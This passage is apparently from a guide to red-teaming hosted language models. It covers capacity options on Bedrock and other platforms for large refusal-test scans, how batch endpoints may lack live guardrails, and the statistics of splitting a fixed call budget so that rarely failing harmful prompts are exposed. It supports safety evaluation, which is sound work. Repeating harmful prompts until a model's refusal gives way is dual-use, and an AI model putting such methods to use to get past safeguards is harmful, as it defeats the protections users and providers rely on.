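Reserved capacity suits continuous testing better than a single scan. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Reserved Tier available now for Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), customers can reserve capacity for Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 for one or three months at a fixed price per 1,000 tokens a minute. If a scan exceeds the reservation, Bedrock automatically sends the extra requests to the pay-as-you-go tier.

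In batch processing, the customer submits a file of prompts and collects the replies later. Bedrock has separate quotas for batch jobs, and one job for Haiku 4.5 can contain between 100 and 100,000 prompts, enough for the whole refusal test. Batch processing doesn't suit adaptive attacks, whose prompts depend on earlier replies.

| Option | Same filters and model version as live traffic? | Best use |
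|---|---|---|
| Quota increase | Yes, if the endpoint and settings stay the same | Any scan, if the platform agrees |
| Several regions | Only if the tester sets them up identically | Large scans on Azure |
| Reserved capacity | Probably, but the tester should check | Regular testing over months |
| Batch processing | Not guaranteed | Large sets of fixed prompts |
| Dedicated Hugging Face endpoint | Not those of a partner's shared service | Open models that the customer will run there |

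A tester can check whether batch or reserved capacity behaves like the live endpoint by sending the control prompts through both and comparing the refusals and block signals. Any attack that works in a batch job also needs to be repeated on the live endpoint, because a guardrail that the batch job lacks may block it there.

### More prompts or more repetitions

If the number of calls is fixed, the tester has to choose between testing more prompts and repeating each one more often. The table shows four ways to divide 17,520 calls. It assumes a correlation of 0.5 between replies to the same prompt, as in the earlier sample-size example, and an overall failure rate of 10%.

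| Prompts × repetitions | Equivalent independent replies | 95% margin on the overall rate | Chance of exposing a prompt that fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 876 × 20 | 1,669 | ±1.4 points | 64% |
| 3,504 × 5 | 5,840 | ±0.8 points | 23% |
| 8,760 × 2 | 11,680 | ±0.5 points | 10% |
| 17,520 × 1 | 17,520 | ±0.4 points | 5% |

More prompts improve the overall estimate only if they are a fair sample of the requests that matter. Thousands of slight variations on the same few requests would add much less information than a reader would expect from the table. Prompts also take work to write and check.

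A tester who wants both a good estimate of the overall rate and a thorough test of the most dangerous requests can split the budget. Sending all 876 prompts five times takes 4,380 calls and provides the overall estimate. The remaining 13,140 calls are enough to send the 219 prompts whose success would do the most harm, a quarter of the set, another 60 times each. With 65 tries per prompt, the tester has a 95% chance of exposing any given prompt in this group that succeeds at least 4.5% of the time. With only 20 tries, the prompt would have to succeed at least 13.9% of the time for the same chance. The overall rate should come only from the first five tries of each prompt, because the extra tries would give the most harmful requests too much weight.
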